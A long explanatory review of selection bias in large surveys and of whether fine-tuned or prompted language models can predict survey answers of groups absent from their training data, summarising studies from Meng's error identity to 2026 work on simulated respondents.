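In 1936, the American magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million answers to a postal poll and predicted a landslide for Alf Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won every state except Maine and Vermont. The magazine had polled mostly its own subscribers and people who owned cars or telephones, so more answers from the same lists would probably have made its editors more confident in the same wrong prediction.

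Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave an exact formula for the error of an average taken from any dataset:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the average in the data minus the average in the whole population, and f is the share of the population that the data include. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much answers vary across the population. It is 0.5 when people split evenly on a yes-or-no question. The correlation, ρ, is between a person's answer and whether the data include that person, measured across the whole population. If people who would say yes are more likely to be in the data, ρ is positive and the average is too high. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it assumes only that the answers are accurate.

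Meng applied the formula to the 2016 US election, in which about 230 million people were eligible to vote. Suppose 2.3 million of them tell pollsters how they will vote, so f is 1% and √(0.99/0.01) is about 9.95. Meng estimated from a large election survey that ρ for Trump voters was about −0.005, meaning they were slightly less likely to report their choice. The size of the error is then 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people has a standard error of 0.5/√400, which is also 2.5 points. So the 2.3 million answers are about as accurate as 400 random ones, even though the usual calculation would give them a margin of error below a tenth of a point.

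In an evenly split population, a correlation of just 0.005 means that 1.05% of people on one side answer and 0.95% of people on the other. A pollster cannot detect this difference from the survey, which contains only people who answered. The best Meng can suggest is to estimate the correlation from similar past studies in which the truth later became known.

The equivalent number of random answers is roughly f/(1 − f) divided by ρ², where f is the share of the population in the data. For a given ρ, it therefore depends on that share and not on the number of people. If ρ were 0.05, data on half of all eligible American voters, some 115 million people, would also be equivalent to only 400 random answers. Reweighting can reduce ρ, but Meng doubts that it often brings ρ down to the level of a random sample, because analysts rarely know how likely each person was to enter the data.

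The identity is about averages, and Meng left predictions about individuals to a later paper. When someone describes a person to a language model, the model's answer need not be the average of its training text, so the identity does not directly bound its errors about her. An accurate average can also hide a badly wrong answer about a small group. If a group makes up 1% of the population and 40% of its members would accept a loan, compared with 75% of everyone else, leaving the group out raises the overall figure by only 0.35 percentage points. For language models, the identity is mainly a reason not to treat the amount of training text as evidence of accuracy.

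### Surveys of vaccination

During the COVID-19 pandemic, statisticians had an unusual chance to check very large surveys against official records. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three surveys with the US health authorities' count of adults who had received a first dose.

| Survey | Answers per round | How it found people | Error in mid-May 2021 |
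|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 | Facebook news feeds | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 | texts and emails to households with known contact details | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 | post to a sample of addresses, with tablets for people who had no internet | 4.2 points |

An error of 17 points in a survey of this size corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.01. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021, the quarter of a million weekly answers on Facebook gave an estimate only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

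The Household Pulse is the most instructive of the three because the Census Bureau reweighted it by race and education. People with no education beyond high school made up 14% of its respondents but 39% of American adults, and the weights fully corrected this. The survey still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points, so people who answered must have differed from people of the same race and education who did not. Bradley and colleagues suspected politics and rural residence, which were linked to both vaccination and who could or would answer. But neither of the two large surveys asked about party or weighted for rural areas. The Xbox poll had asked about party and past vote, which probably explains much of why it did better.

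Reweighting also explains little of the smaller survey's greater accuracy. Most of the difference came from whom each survey reached. When the researchers weighted one round of Axios-Ipsos by age and gender alone, it overestimated vaccination by 2 points. Facebook's survey, with much the same weights, overestimated it by 11 points at the time.

A biased source can get even comparisons wrong. In March 2021, the two large surveys ranked the states by vaccination rate in an order that barely resembled the official one, although their rankings were much closer to it by May. Both surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

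The official count may also have been wrong, but the researchers allowed for errors of up to 10% in it. Small samples can be inaccurate too. Two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys they checked also missed the official figure. Studies elsewhere found similar problems. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports average errors of 37 points for a survey with about 25,000 answers a week and 14 points for one with about 2,700. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* reports a median error of 9.8 points across 34 German surveys.

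### What must one know before moving a finding?

A lender who predicts 40% for the new group assumes that the acceptance rates are the same there. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) presents a general theory of transportability, meaning when such assumptions allow someone to apply a finding from one population to another. The theory is mainly about cause and effect, such as what a medical treatment does.

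In their first example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles, measure the effect of a treatment at each age, and want to know its average effect in New York, where people are older. The natural method is to multiply the effect at each age by the share of New Yorkers of that age and add up the results. This is the same calculation that gave 40% in the loan example, and it gives the right answer if the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age.

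Now suppose the researchers recorded language skills instead of age, and found that New Yorkers' skills were better. Language skill does not influence how the treatment works, but it tends to increase with age, which does. If New Yorkers are the same ages as people in Los Angeles but learn earlier, the Los Angeles result applies to them unchanged. If they are older, the result needs adjusting. Both explanations fit the recorded data, so the researchers cannot tell which is right by analysing the data further. They need to know something about how people in the two cities acquire language.

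The adjustment changes again if the researchers recorded something that the treatment affects, such as cholesterol when the outcome is heart disease. Under further assumptions about what differs between the populations, they should weight the result for each cholesterol level by how common that level is among people in the new population who take the treatment, instead of among everyone there.

Pearl and Bareinboim handle such cases by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and marking every variable whose causes might work differently in the two populations. They assume that the causes of any unmarked variable work the same way in both. A set of rules then shows whether the finding can be applied to the new population, and what researchers would need to measure there first. If every variable is marked, no finding can be applied, and researchers have to study the new population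 from scratch.

The person drawing the diagram must therefore know where the populations may differ, but not by how much. In the loan example, if only wage-earning is marked, the lender needs just the new group's share of wage earners and can then reweight. If the decision to accept is marked, the lender has to ask people in the new group about their decisions or find out some other way. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that this requires a lot of knowledge, but they consider it necessary for applying any finding to another population. For an unrepresented group, someone has to judge that a mechanism is the same as in the base, often with very little evidence.

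### A bound on learning across domains

Computer scientists have studied the same problem for programs that learn from examples. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a program that learns a rule in one setting, the source, and applies it in another, the target. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from many people's email and then has to work for a new user. Leaving aside a term for sampling error, they proved that

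target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance + λ

The distance measures how differently the inputs are distributed in the two settings, counting only differences that the kind of rule the program can learn could detect. Estimating it takes only unlabelled examples from the target, such as the new user's unsorted email. The last term, λ, is the sum of the errors that the best single rule would make in the two settings. If no rule does well in both, λ is large, and training on the source alone cannot be expected to give a good result. Estimating λ requires correct answers from the target. A program's designers can therefore measure a difference in composition without those answers, but they must either collect some to check that λ is small or assume that it is.

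In the loan example, the best rule for the base predicts that wage earners accept and others refuse. It is wrong for 21% of people in the base. In the new group, it would be wrong for 28% if the rates are the same and for 78% if they are the opposite. The bound is above 100% in both cases, so the lender could not use it to tell whether the rule would fail. The bound guarantees a low error rate when its terms are small, but a large value does not show that a rule will do badly.

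Ben-David and colleagues also studied how to combine many source examples with a few from the target. The best weighting of the two sets depends on the distance between the settings and the number of examples from each. In a test of classifying texts as positive or negative, a suitable weighting did better than using either set alone or counting every example equally.

### What a model may have learned elsewhere

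The optimist's best reply is that a language model has much more information than the lender. The lender had one survey of the base, while the model was trained on textbooks on farm credit, studies of village moneylenders, histories of debt and much else. It may well have learned from these that farmers borrow before planting and repay after the harvest. If so, it could predict that people without wages will accept the loan, even though the survey suggests the opposite and nobody in the new group has written anything.

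The statistics don't rule this out. No amount of data from the base would have shown the lender that the rates were different, but reports about other farmers might have. Pearl and Bareinboim's method requires knowledge of where two populations may differ, and a broadly trained model might supply it more often than a lender who has never left the city.

A model might even learn why mechanisms vary. If its training data describes thirty places where people without wages are keener to borrow when their income is more seasonal, it could use the seasonality of income in another place to make a reasonable guess about borrowing there. This assumes that the new place follows the same pattern. A community that rejects interest on religious grounds would not, though the training data probably describes such communities too. Each step like this replaces one assumption of similarity with another, usually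 weaker one, but somebody still has to test the last assumption.

The other sources are also skewed. Lenders keep records of people who borrowed and know much less about those who never applied, so ρ is unlikely to be zero in their reports either. The sources may also disagree. If farmers in some places are eager to borrow and those in others fear losing their land, the model has to infer which of them the new group resembles. A short description of the group may not be enough to tell, and some groups, such as herders who lend each other cattle, might resemble neither.

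Experiments can measure how often a model gets this right, and they need not be expensive. The lender could record the model's prediction, then survey a hundred people in the new group. Researchers can do much the same with existing surveys by leaving one group out of a model's training.

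## Can models predict the answers of groups left out of training?

Researchers can test the optimistic argument by fine-tuning a language model on survey answers from some groups and comparing its predictions for the groups left out with their real answers. Several teams did this in 2025. Fine-tuning improved predictions for the missing groups too, in one case almost as much as for the groups in the data. This is the best experimental evidence for the optimists, but its strength depends on what each team left out and on what the pre-training data already contained about the missing people.

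### Fine-tuning on 22 American groups

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to predict what share of a group would choose each answer to a survey question. They used 3,229 multiple-choice questions from a panel of Americans that the Pew Research Center surveys regularly. For each question, they calculated how 22 groups had answered, including women, Southerners, Republicans, Muslims and people who never finished high school. They then tested the models on about 500 contentious questions from other rounds of the panel. The test included 23 groups that the fine-tuning data did not name, four of them age groups.

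The researchers scored each prediction by its Wasserstein distance from the real answers, which measures how much of the predicted distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the real one. To calculate it, they compared the real and predicted shares of people choosing each option or an earlier one, then added up the absolute differences. Suppose half of a group answers "very likely" and half "somewhat likely". If a model puts 10% of the group at "not very likely" instead of "somewhat likely", one option away, its error is 0.1. If it puts them at "very unlikely", two options away, the error is 0.2.

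Even a perfect prediction would not score zero, because a survey reaches only some members of a group and a second sample would answer slightly differently. Suh and colleagues estimated this floor by repeatedly drawing new samples from the real respondents and measuring how far each one was from the original. They then calculated how much of the avoidable error fine-tuning removed, compared with persona prompting alone:

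relative improvement = (error before − error after) / (error before − floor)

Fine-tuning reduced the error for people aged 65 and over from 0.195 to 0.115. The floor was 0.013, so 0.182 of the original error was avoidable, and fine-tuning removed 44% of that.

Predictions improved by an average of 44.7% for the four age groups and 43.1% for all 23 missing groups, compared with 46.7% for the 22 groups in the fine-tuning data. Leaving a group out therefore reduced the improvement only slightly on average, though some groups did much worse than others.

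| Group missing from fine-tuning | Error before | Error after | Floor | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.208 | 0.107 | 0.026 | 55% |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.195 | 0.115 | 0.013 | 44% |
| Postgraduate degree | 0.174 | 0.106 | 0.015 | 43% |
| High school graduate | 0.144 | 0.092 | 0.017 | 41% |
| Orthodox Christian | 0.221 | 0.180 | 0.083 | 30% |
| Race "other" | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.050 | 28% |

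Suh and colleagues suspect that predictions for the last group were poor because it combines people of many backgrounds, whose opinions are hard to infer from those of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans.

These percentages look better partly because the model's predictions were so poor to begin with. The model was a small version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. With persona prompting alone, its average error on the 22 groups was 0.173, only slightly better than the 0.178 from assuming that every option was equally popular. Llama 3, a newer model with ten times as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), started at 0.138 and reached 0.094 after fine-tuning. It had less room to improve, but its predictions were better than Llama 2's both before and after fine-tuning.

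The test also left out less than it seems to, because members of the missing groups still contributed to the totals for other groups. Suh and colleagues withheld only each missing group's label and separate results. For example, the fine-tuning data never linked an answer to a person's age, but the figures for how women or Republicans answered a question included those over 65. The same is true of Orthodox Christians and all the other missing groups.

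### Between and beyond the groups in the data

The fine-tuning data named only two of six education levels, "did not finish high school" and "college graduate". Real respondents with very different levels of education disagree more than those with similar levels. After fine-tuning, the model's predictions showed this pattern across all six levels, including the four missing from the data. Before fine-tuning, they did not show it, and naming an education level in the prompt did not bring the predictions closer to that group's answers in particular.

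Three of the missing levels lie between the two in the data: high school graduates, people with some college but no degree, and people with an associate's degree, which usually takes two years. A model can do fairly well on these by predicting something between the answers of the two groups it was trained on. Statisticians call this interpolation, and it is useful because surveys often have such gaps. But it works only if the missing group's answers to the question really do lie between those of the other groups. In the loan example, the farmers who borrow before planting did not lie between the wage earners and the students. They were keener on a loan than the students and, in the case where the rates were reversed, keener than the wage earners too.

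Other results involve extrapolation. The training data covered conservatives, moderates and liberals, but not people who called themselves very conservative or very liberal. Predictions for these two groups improved by 55% and 51%, among the largest gains in the study. Their errors had been unusually large before training but ended up close to those for other groups. So the model could extend a trend slightly beyond its training data, at least for groups whose opinions Americans write about a great deal.

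### Leaving out whole countries

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, ran a harder test. They used the World Values Survey, in which more than 80,000 people in 66 countries answered the same questions between 2017 and 2022. They fine-tuned seven models on answers from 46 countries and tested them on countries with no respondents in the fine-tuning data. One test set contained eight African countries, including Ethiopia, Kenya and Egypt. Another contained eleven medium-GDP countries, such as Peru, Thailand and Greece.

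The researchers also repeated the tests with a random country's name in each prompt. If a model has learned what is particular to Kenya, naming Peru in the prompt instead should make its predictions for Kenya much worse. The table gives Wasserstein distances in the African countries for a small version of Llama 3 from 2024, which had the lowest average error of the seven models after fine-tuning.

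| | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, random country name | Fine-tuned, correct country name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from the fine-tuning data | 0.139 | 0.077 | 0.060 |
| New questions | 0.126 | 0.082 | 0.080 |

On questions from the fine-tuning data, the model made less than half the error it had made before. But nearly four fifths of this gain remained when the prompt named a random country. On new questions, the correct name made almost no difference by this measure. By another measure that Cao and colleagues used, it accounted for about a sixth of the gain. (A random name sometimes belongs to a similar country, so the comparison may understate how much the correct name matters.)

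Most of what the model learned, then, was how people in general answer questions like these. An optimist can welcome that result because it means people in the missing countries answered many of the questions much as people elsewhere did, as the argument's first premise would suggest. However, a model can predict what Kenyans have in common with everyone else without knowing about Kenya. The correct country name mattered most when the model had already seen answers to the same question from 46 other countries. All the models also predicted smaller differences between countries than the survey found.

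The models generally predicted answers to new questions less well than answers from new countries. The herder's case involves both difficulties, because few surveys ask about cattle lent to a cousin.

Cao and colleagues also used Pew's Global Attitudes Survey to check how often Llama 3 picked a country's most common answer. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 44.6% to 56.8% in the medium-GDP countries missing from the fine-tuning data, and from 47.2% to 56.2% in ten countries that were included. Leaving a country out did no visible harm here. Still, the researchers called the performance of even their best models "far from perfect" and advised against using them to simulate surveys for now.

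### Rare combinations of traits

Huang, Li and Shao (2025) observed in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* that a model may be unable to predict how many people like sports cars, but can predict that young people like them more than middle-aged people do. Their method first fine-tunes a model on a sample of real answers. It then compares pairs of backgrounds that differ in one trait, such as living in a city or in the country, to estimate how answers typically shift with that trait. Finally, it trains the model to apply this shift when predicting the answers of the smaller group in each pair, so that predictions for rare groups use information from common ones.

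This method resembles the formula that predicted the 2012 election from Xbox players, which had an adjustment for each trait, and it rests on a similar assumption. Huang and colleagues reason that if the traits are independent, moving from the city to the countryside should shift answers by the same amount whatever a person's other traits are. A mechanism difference would break this rule. The method still worked on surveys where the traits were correlated.

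In this study, a background is an exact combination of five or six answers. One example is a 64-year-old German woman who is extremely interested in politics, has no trust in parties and places herself slightly right of centre. Categories this narrow leave many combinations with few or no respondents. In two examples from the European Social Survey, the model's predictions stayed accurate for combinations absent from its sample. This is good evidence for the weak version of the optimistic argument, but the sample still contained other German women, other 64-year-olds and other people who distrust parties.

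Huang and colleagues used the same split of countries and questions as Cao and colleagues. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, their method reduced Llama 3's error by 21% on new questions in familiar countries, by 12% on familiar questions in new countries, and by 9% when both were new. They suggest that the gain is smaller in new countries because the model learned its shifts from the familiar countries, and those shifts may not match elsewhere. They report the same pattern for two newer Qwen3 models. However, the errors they give for ordinary fine-tuning of these models are identical to those Cao and colleagues published for different models, so the Qwen3 comparisons are less reliable.

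The method did best when the researchers already had some real answers to the question. For more than 90% of backgrounds, its estimates using samples of 1,000 to 4,000 people were closer to the full survey than the samples themselves were. Huang and colleagues calculate that it could reach a given accuracy with 53% to 69% fewer respondents. This is a strong case for using a model to improve estimates from a small survey, but it provides little evidence of how well the method works for groups with no survey at all.

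### New experiments on familiar people

Some of the most impressive results come from tests that left out studies instead of groups. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published one in *Nature* in July 2026, using 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples and 119,330 participants in total. In a typical survey experiment, some people read one message and others read a different one, and the effect is the difference between their average answers. The 70 experiments contained 469 such effects. The researchers gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, the materials from each experiment and asked it to answer as people with fictional profiles. Each profile included age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook, according to *Der berechenbare Mensch* in the German newspaper taz.

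The effects GPT-4 predicted correlated strongly with the real ones, and it was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. The correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted when the model's training data ended, so it cannot have come only from memorizing results. (A 2024 working paper, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, gave a correlation of 0.85. That figure is for an earlier version of the archive, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants.)

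A high correlation can hide large errors in the size of effects. If every prediction were twice the real effect, the correlation would still be perfect. GPT-4 did overestimate effects by a factor of about two, as human forecasters also tend to do. Predicting an effect is also different from predicting what people think. Suppose a message raises support for a policy from 50% to 52%, and a model predicts a rise from 70% to 74%. The model gets the direction right and the size within a factor of two, but its estimate of support before the message is 20 points too high.

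The economist Steve Bickley, reviewing the published study, notes that GPT-4 did well across demographic groups but somewhat better for white and Republican samples. All these groups are American and write a great deal, so the comparison shows little about groups that appear much less in the training data. GPT-4's predictions were also weaker in a second archive of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, some from experiments outside surveys, but they were still about as accurate as the pooled predictions of experts.

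Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) added fine-tuning to this kind of test in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. The researchers report that in studies entirely absent from the fine-tuning data, their best model's predictions were 36% better aligned with the distribution of people's answers.

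Both studies are good evidence that models can predict how people will respond to something new, but they don't show whether models can predict the responses of people missing from the training data, such as the herder. A model that has read millions of words by Americans may be very good at predicting how Americans will respond to something new and still be no good at predicting how the herder will.

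### Unseen in fine-tuning or unseen altogether

When researchers call a group unseen, they usually mean that their fine-tuning data did not include it. The model's pre-training data may still have included many texts by or about the group. Older Americans have written many books, letters to newspapers and forum posts. There is less text by Ethiopians and Kenyans, but there is a great deal of journalism and research about both countries.

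The education result depended on knowledge from pre-training. The fine-tuning data of Suh and colleagues did not explain what an associate's degree is. To place people with this degree between high school dropouts and college graduates, the model had to know already that it requires more schooling than high school and less than a bachelor's degree. A program without pre-training would have had only an unfamiliar label to work with.

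A likely explanation is that fine-tuning taught the model to use knowledge it already had. Before fine-tuning, it made little use of the labels in its prompts. Afterwards it responded to them, even for levels of education that were not in the fine-tuning data. This suggests that a model which has read about shared herds might learn to apply that knowledge without any fine-tuning data from herders. If this explanation is right, a group can be left out of fine-tuning, but only if pre-training covered it well enough.

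The surveys themselves may also be in the pre-training text. Pew and the World Values Survey publish their results, and journalists and academics discuss them country by country. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* describes a test on 125 countries without fine-tuning. The researchers saw no need to separate training countries from test countries, because language models "require no training data". The models needed no data from the researchers, but their pre-training text could have included similar results. The researchers ran three extra checks for memorization.

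Ashokkumar and colleagues could deal with this problem by separately analyzing experiments that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. The same method does not work for groups of people such as herders, because people had been writing about them for centuries before the training data ended.

### People whom surveys do not reach

Most of this evidence is American. One exception is *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, which tested 27 models, without fine-tuning, on the reactions of 1,511 people in Serbia to social media posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.29 at predicting whether a particular person would like or dislike a post. A conventional program that learned from the wording of the posts scored 0.36. The researchers concluded that the models' success came from the content of the posts and not from an ability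 to simulate individuals. The comparison slightly favours the conventional program, which learned from real reactions, but the result fits what Cao and colleagues found with random country names.

Even the international surveys leave many people out. Cao and colleagues used only countries with more than 1,000 respondents and scored each country as a whole. A model can therefore score well on a country while making large errors about a small group such as herders.

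Surveys are also less useful for checking predictions about small groups. In the study by Suh and colleagues, the floor was 0.013 for people aged 65 and over. For Muslims, who made up less than 1% of respondents in one round of the panel, it was 0.089, not much lower than the fine-tuned model's error for many larger groups. With so few respondents, researchers can hardly tell a good prediction from an excellent one, and for a group with no respondents they cannot score the prediction at all.

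Published results probably overstate how well models can predict the answers of unrepresented groups. People are easier to survey if they have a phone, a fixed address and a language the interviewer speaks, and the same things make them more likely to appear in text. So the groups researchers can test a model on tend to be the ones best represented in its training data. The experiments don't measure how much worse it does on the rest.

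### What a stricter test would look like

A stricter test would control what the model reads in pre-training. Researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same text, except that one copy would get nothing by or about a chosen group. They would then fine-tune both on surveys of other groups and compare their predictions for the excluded group. If the copy without the text did just as well, that would be real evidence for the strong version of the optimistic argument. If it did much worse, the other copy's accuracy must have come largely from text by or about the group. Removing every relevant document would be difficult. A small model may also reason less well than a large one, so its failure would not show that larger models would fail too.

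A cheaper alternative is to test an existing model on a group that little has been written about. The researchers would record the model's predictions first, then interview a random sample of the group in person and in its own language. Because the answers would be new, they could not have been in the model's training data. At least some of the questions should cover areas where life in the group may work differently, such as whether someone would sell an animal to repay a debt. Members of the group should help write them.

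The model's score would mean little without a comparison. One comparison is the average answer of neighbouring groups, which would show whether the model had any information specific to this group. Another is the same model's prediction with a different group's name in the prompt. A third is an estimate from 20 or 30 members of the group, since the practical choice is often between a model and a small survey. The researchers would also need to repeat the test on several groups and report each result separately, because an average improvement of 43% can include groups where the improvement was only 28%.

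Researchers could not run even this test on people whom interviewers cannot reach. Where they can run it, it would give them a few hundred real answers from the group, which they could then use to correct the model.

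## Do simulated members of a group resemble its members?

Critics say a model's inferences about a group reflect outsiders' assumptions. If so, a simulated member should sound more like an outsider pretending to be a member than like a real member. Researchers can check this by collecting answers from members, from outsiders imitating members, and from a model, then measuring whether the model's answers are closer to the members' or to the imitations.

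Critics doubt that simulated members of a group resemble real ones, because outsiders often write the text that names the group. Blind people, for example, write about food, football and politics, and usually have no reason to mention that they are blind. So prompting a model to speak as a blind person steers it towards text that is often by charities, doctors, novelists and relatives. Critics also expect the simulated members of a group to be too similar to one another.

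### Members and imitators

Wang and colleagues ran this test with 3,200 participants in the United States and 16 identities, including women, Black men, Baby Boomers and people with impaired vision. For each identity, they collected 100 free-text answers from members, 100 from outsiders who answered as they imagined a member would, and 100 from each of four models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models. Before comparing the answers, they deleted words that revealed the identity, such as "woman".

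They used six measures of similarity. Two compared the words in the answers, two their meaning, and two where they fell on a five-point scale. With four models, this made 24 comparisons for each identity on each question. For each, they checked whether the model's answers were closer to the imitations by more than chance would explain.

When asked what it is like to live with a particular identity in America, the models gave answers that were closer to the imitations most often for three groups: people with impaired vision (18 of 24 comparisons), non-binary people (16 of 24) and White people (23 of 24). On two questions about politics, the counts were 27 of 48 for people with impaired vision and 32 of 48 for non-binary people, but only 15 of 48 for White people. The counts for Generation Z and women were just over half. The effect did not appear in labelling tasks, such as judging whether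 a message was offensive, where identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

These counts measure how often the models were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to what members wrote, but not how much closer. For many identities, the imitations did not differ significantly from the members' writing, so a model can be closer to the imitations without being far from the members.

The result for White people is the most surprising. White Americans have written a great deal of the English text on the internet, so a lack of coverage can hardly explain it. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people seldom mention being White because they think of it as normal, so the phrase "White person" appears more often when other people write about them. Descriptions of people with impaired vision and non-binary people may also come more often from others, in their case because the public discusses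 them a lot. If this is right, errors depend on who writes about whom as well as on how much data there is.

It also means that a model may have learned a group's own views without connecting them to the group's name. Wang and colleagues tested a remedy that uses personal names, which often appear next to what people write. Instead of asking GPT-4 to speak as a Black man, for example, they told it that it was Darnell Pierre. Such names often brought the answers for Black men and Black women closer to what members of those groups had written, but a gap remained, and the names did not help for Black men on one of the small models. Names helped less for White people.

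This supports the optimist's view, since part of the error came from how the researchers prompted the model. But a name doesn't indicate whether someone is blind or non-binary. It would also do little to help a model simulate the herder if people with names like hers have written almost nothing, because the model would have almost none of their views to draw on.

A model can also judge groups more harshly than the people whose text it learned from. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues asked 193 people and five open models to rate 50 groups defined by several traits at once. The models rated groups such as Black, gay and transgender women more negatively than the human raters did, and White, heterosexual men more positively. Someone who used these models to study prejudice would have overestimated how much the human raters expressed,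 though the raters may have softened their answers because they knew researchers would read them.

### Why simulated people are too alike

In the study by Wang and colleagues, flattening was more widespread than the lean towards outsiders. All four models gave less varied answers than real members of the groups on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to the same question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically used only three points on the five-point scale. When the researchers asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models often wrote about other people ignoring their pronouns. One human participant was happy with both "he" and "they", and another wrote about who "qualifies" as non-binary.

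The training objective that Wang and colleagues blame for this lack of variety explains at most part of it, because that objective also penalizes a model for understating a minority view. Fine-tuning probably contributes too. The two GPT models gave the least varied answers, and the researchers think this is likely due to the training that makes them behave as their developers want.

Another cause is simulating one person at a time. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (Özkan, 2026) used the profiles of real survey respondents in Turkey to simulate individual voters in a past national election. The largest party won 42.6% of the real vote but 88.0% of the simulated vote. This could happen if one party is the most likely choice, even by a small margin, for almost every kind of voter, and the model always picks the most likely choice. Each guess would be reasonable on its own, but together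 they would overstate the party's support.

Adding randomness does not solve the problem. A setting called temperature controls how much a model's choices vary. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1.4, an option with a 90% probability against a single alternative still has an 83% probability. The same change applies to every word the model writes, so its sentences become incoherent before its opinions become varied enough. At 1.4, GPT-4 wrote nonsense, and its answers were still less varied than people's on three of the four measures that Wang and colleagues used. In Özkan's tests, temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3 did not change how much simulated people disagreed.

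Models predict more accurately when asked about the whole group at once. When Özkan asked three recent models what share of people would choose each answer, their predictions came 7 to 10 points closer to the real survey on a 100-point scale. But the spread of answers went from too narrow, at about half the real spread, to too wide, at 1.26 to 1.37 times the real spread.

This may explain why studies seem to contradict each other. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, found that simulated answers varied more within a group than real ones did, and they dispute the usual claim that models understate the variety within groups. They asked each model to divide 1,000 imaginary members of a group among the possible answers, a method close to Özkan's. So a model may show too little variety when it plays one person at a time and too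 much when it describes the whole group.

### What the name of a country adds

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Chuyao Wang, 2026) examines how much of a description a model uses. Wang used two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to simulate how 685 respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey would answer 42 of its questions. For each question, Wang averaged the simulated answers in each country and correlated these averages with the real ones. The table shows the median correlation across the questions for the better model.

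| What the prompt said about each person | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Sex and age | −0.03 |
| Country | 0.52 |
| Sex, age and country | 0.52 |
| Full profile of 20 characteristics, including country | 0.44 |
| No model: average of neighbouring countries | 0.55 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from naming the country. Details about education, income, politics and family did not consistently improve the results, and some made them worse. The model responded to the name itself, since giving respondents the wrong country lowered the correlation more than leaving the country out.

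The simulations were almost useless for telling apart people in the same country. The typical correlation between a simulated person's answers and the real person's was below 0.03, while an ordinary statistical formula using five background facts reached 0.21. When Wang ran the simulation again, 95% of the variation among simulated people in the same country turned out to be random.

Averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries worked about as well as the model for ranking countries and much better for estimating the actual figures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average's typical error was 0.056, compared with 0.180 for the model with full profiles. The average was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. So in Europe, where the neighbours have surveys, a researcher who needs a figure for a missing country would do better to average the neighbours' results than to use the model.

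Some of the model's errors came from the format of the questions. On 13 of them, a low number meant a stronger answer, but the prompt gave only the range of numbers and didn't say what the ends meant. The model ranked countries backwards on ten of these, with a correlation of −0.82 on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Explaining the ends of the scale in words largely fixed this, so the model had more information about the countries than its first answers suggested. But the unlabelled scales cannot explain why the neighbours' average was also more accurate on nearly all the other questions.

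The model did best on subjects such as trust in the police and parliament, and badly on people's health, income and sense of safety after dark. Wang's tentative explanation is that it reproduces what people say in public about a country rather than what residents report about themselves. That would be the outsider problem again, applied to whole countries. The evidence is thin, because the questions about health, income and safety were also among those with reversed scales. Still, people make a similar mistake. Wang cites a study of 49 cultures in which people largely agreed about what each nation's typical citizen was like, but this picture did not match the citizens' measured personalities.

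### Whole people instead of separate answers

A simulation can get the percentages right on every question and still contain few realistic people. Suppose half the people in a village keep cattle, and the same half owe help to relatives. A simulated village could match both percentages even if none of its cattle keepers owed help to relatives.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, designed a measure that detects this. They treat each person as a list of answers to 100 questions. The distance between two people is the average difference between their answers, from 0 if they agree on everything to 1 if they are as far apart as possible. For each real person, the researchers find the nearest simulated person and the nearest other real person. They then calculate

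respondent coverage gap = D(simulated) / D(real)

where D(simulated) is the distance within which 95% of real people have a simulated match, and D(real) is the distance within which 95% have a real one. If 95% of people have another real person within 0.30 but need to go out to 0.36 to find a simulated one, the gap is 1.2. A simulation as good as a second sample of real people would score about 1.

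Kumagae and Kaneko used the American part of the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies. They described groups to each model by traits such as sex and age, generated 100 people per group and compared them with 100 real members. They also tested three statistical methods fitted to the real members' answers.

| | Values survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.001 | 1.000 |
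| Fitted: answers linked in pairs | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Fitted: two types of respondent | 1.105 | 1.143 |
| Fitted: each answer drawn independently | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| gemma-4-12B | 1.199 | 1.332 |
| gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 1.218 | 1.353 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.346 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 1.272 | 1.370 |
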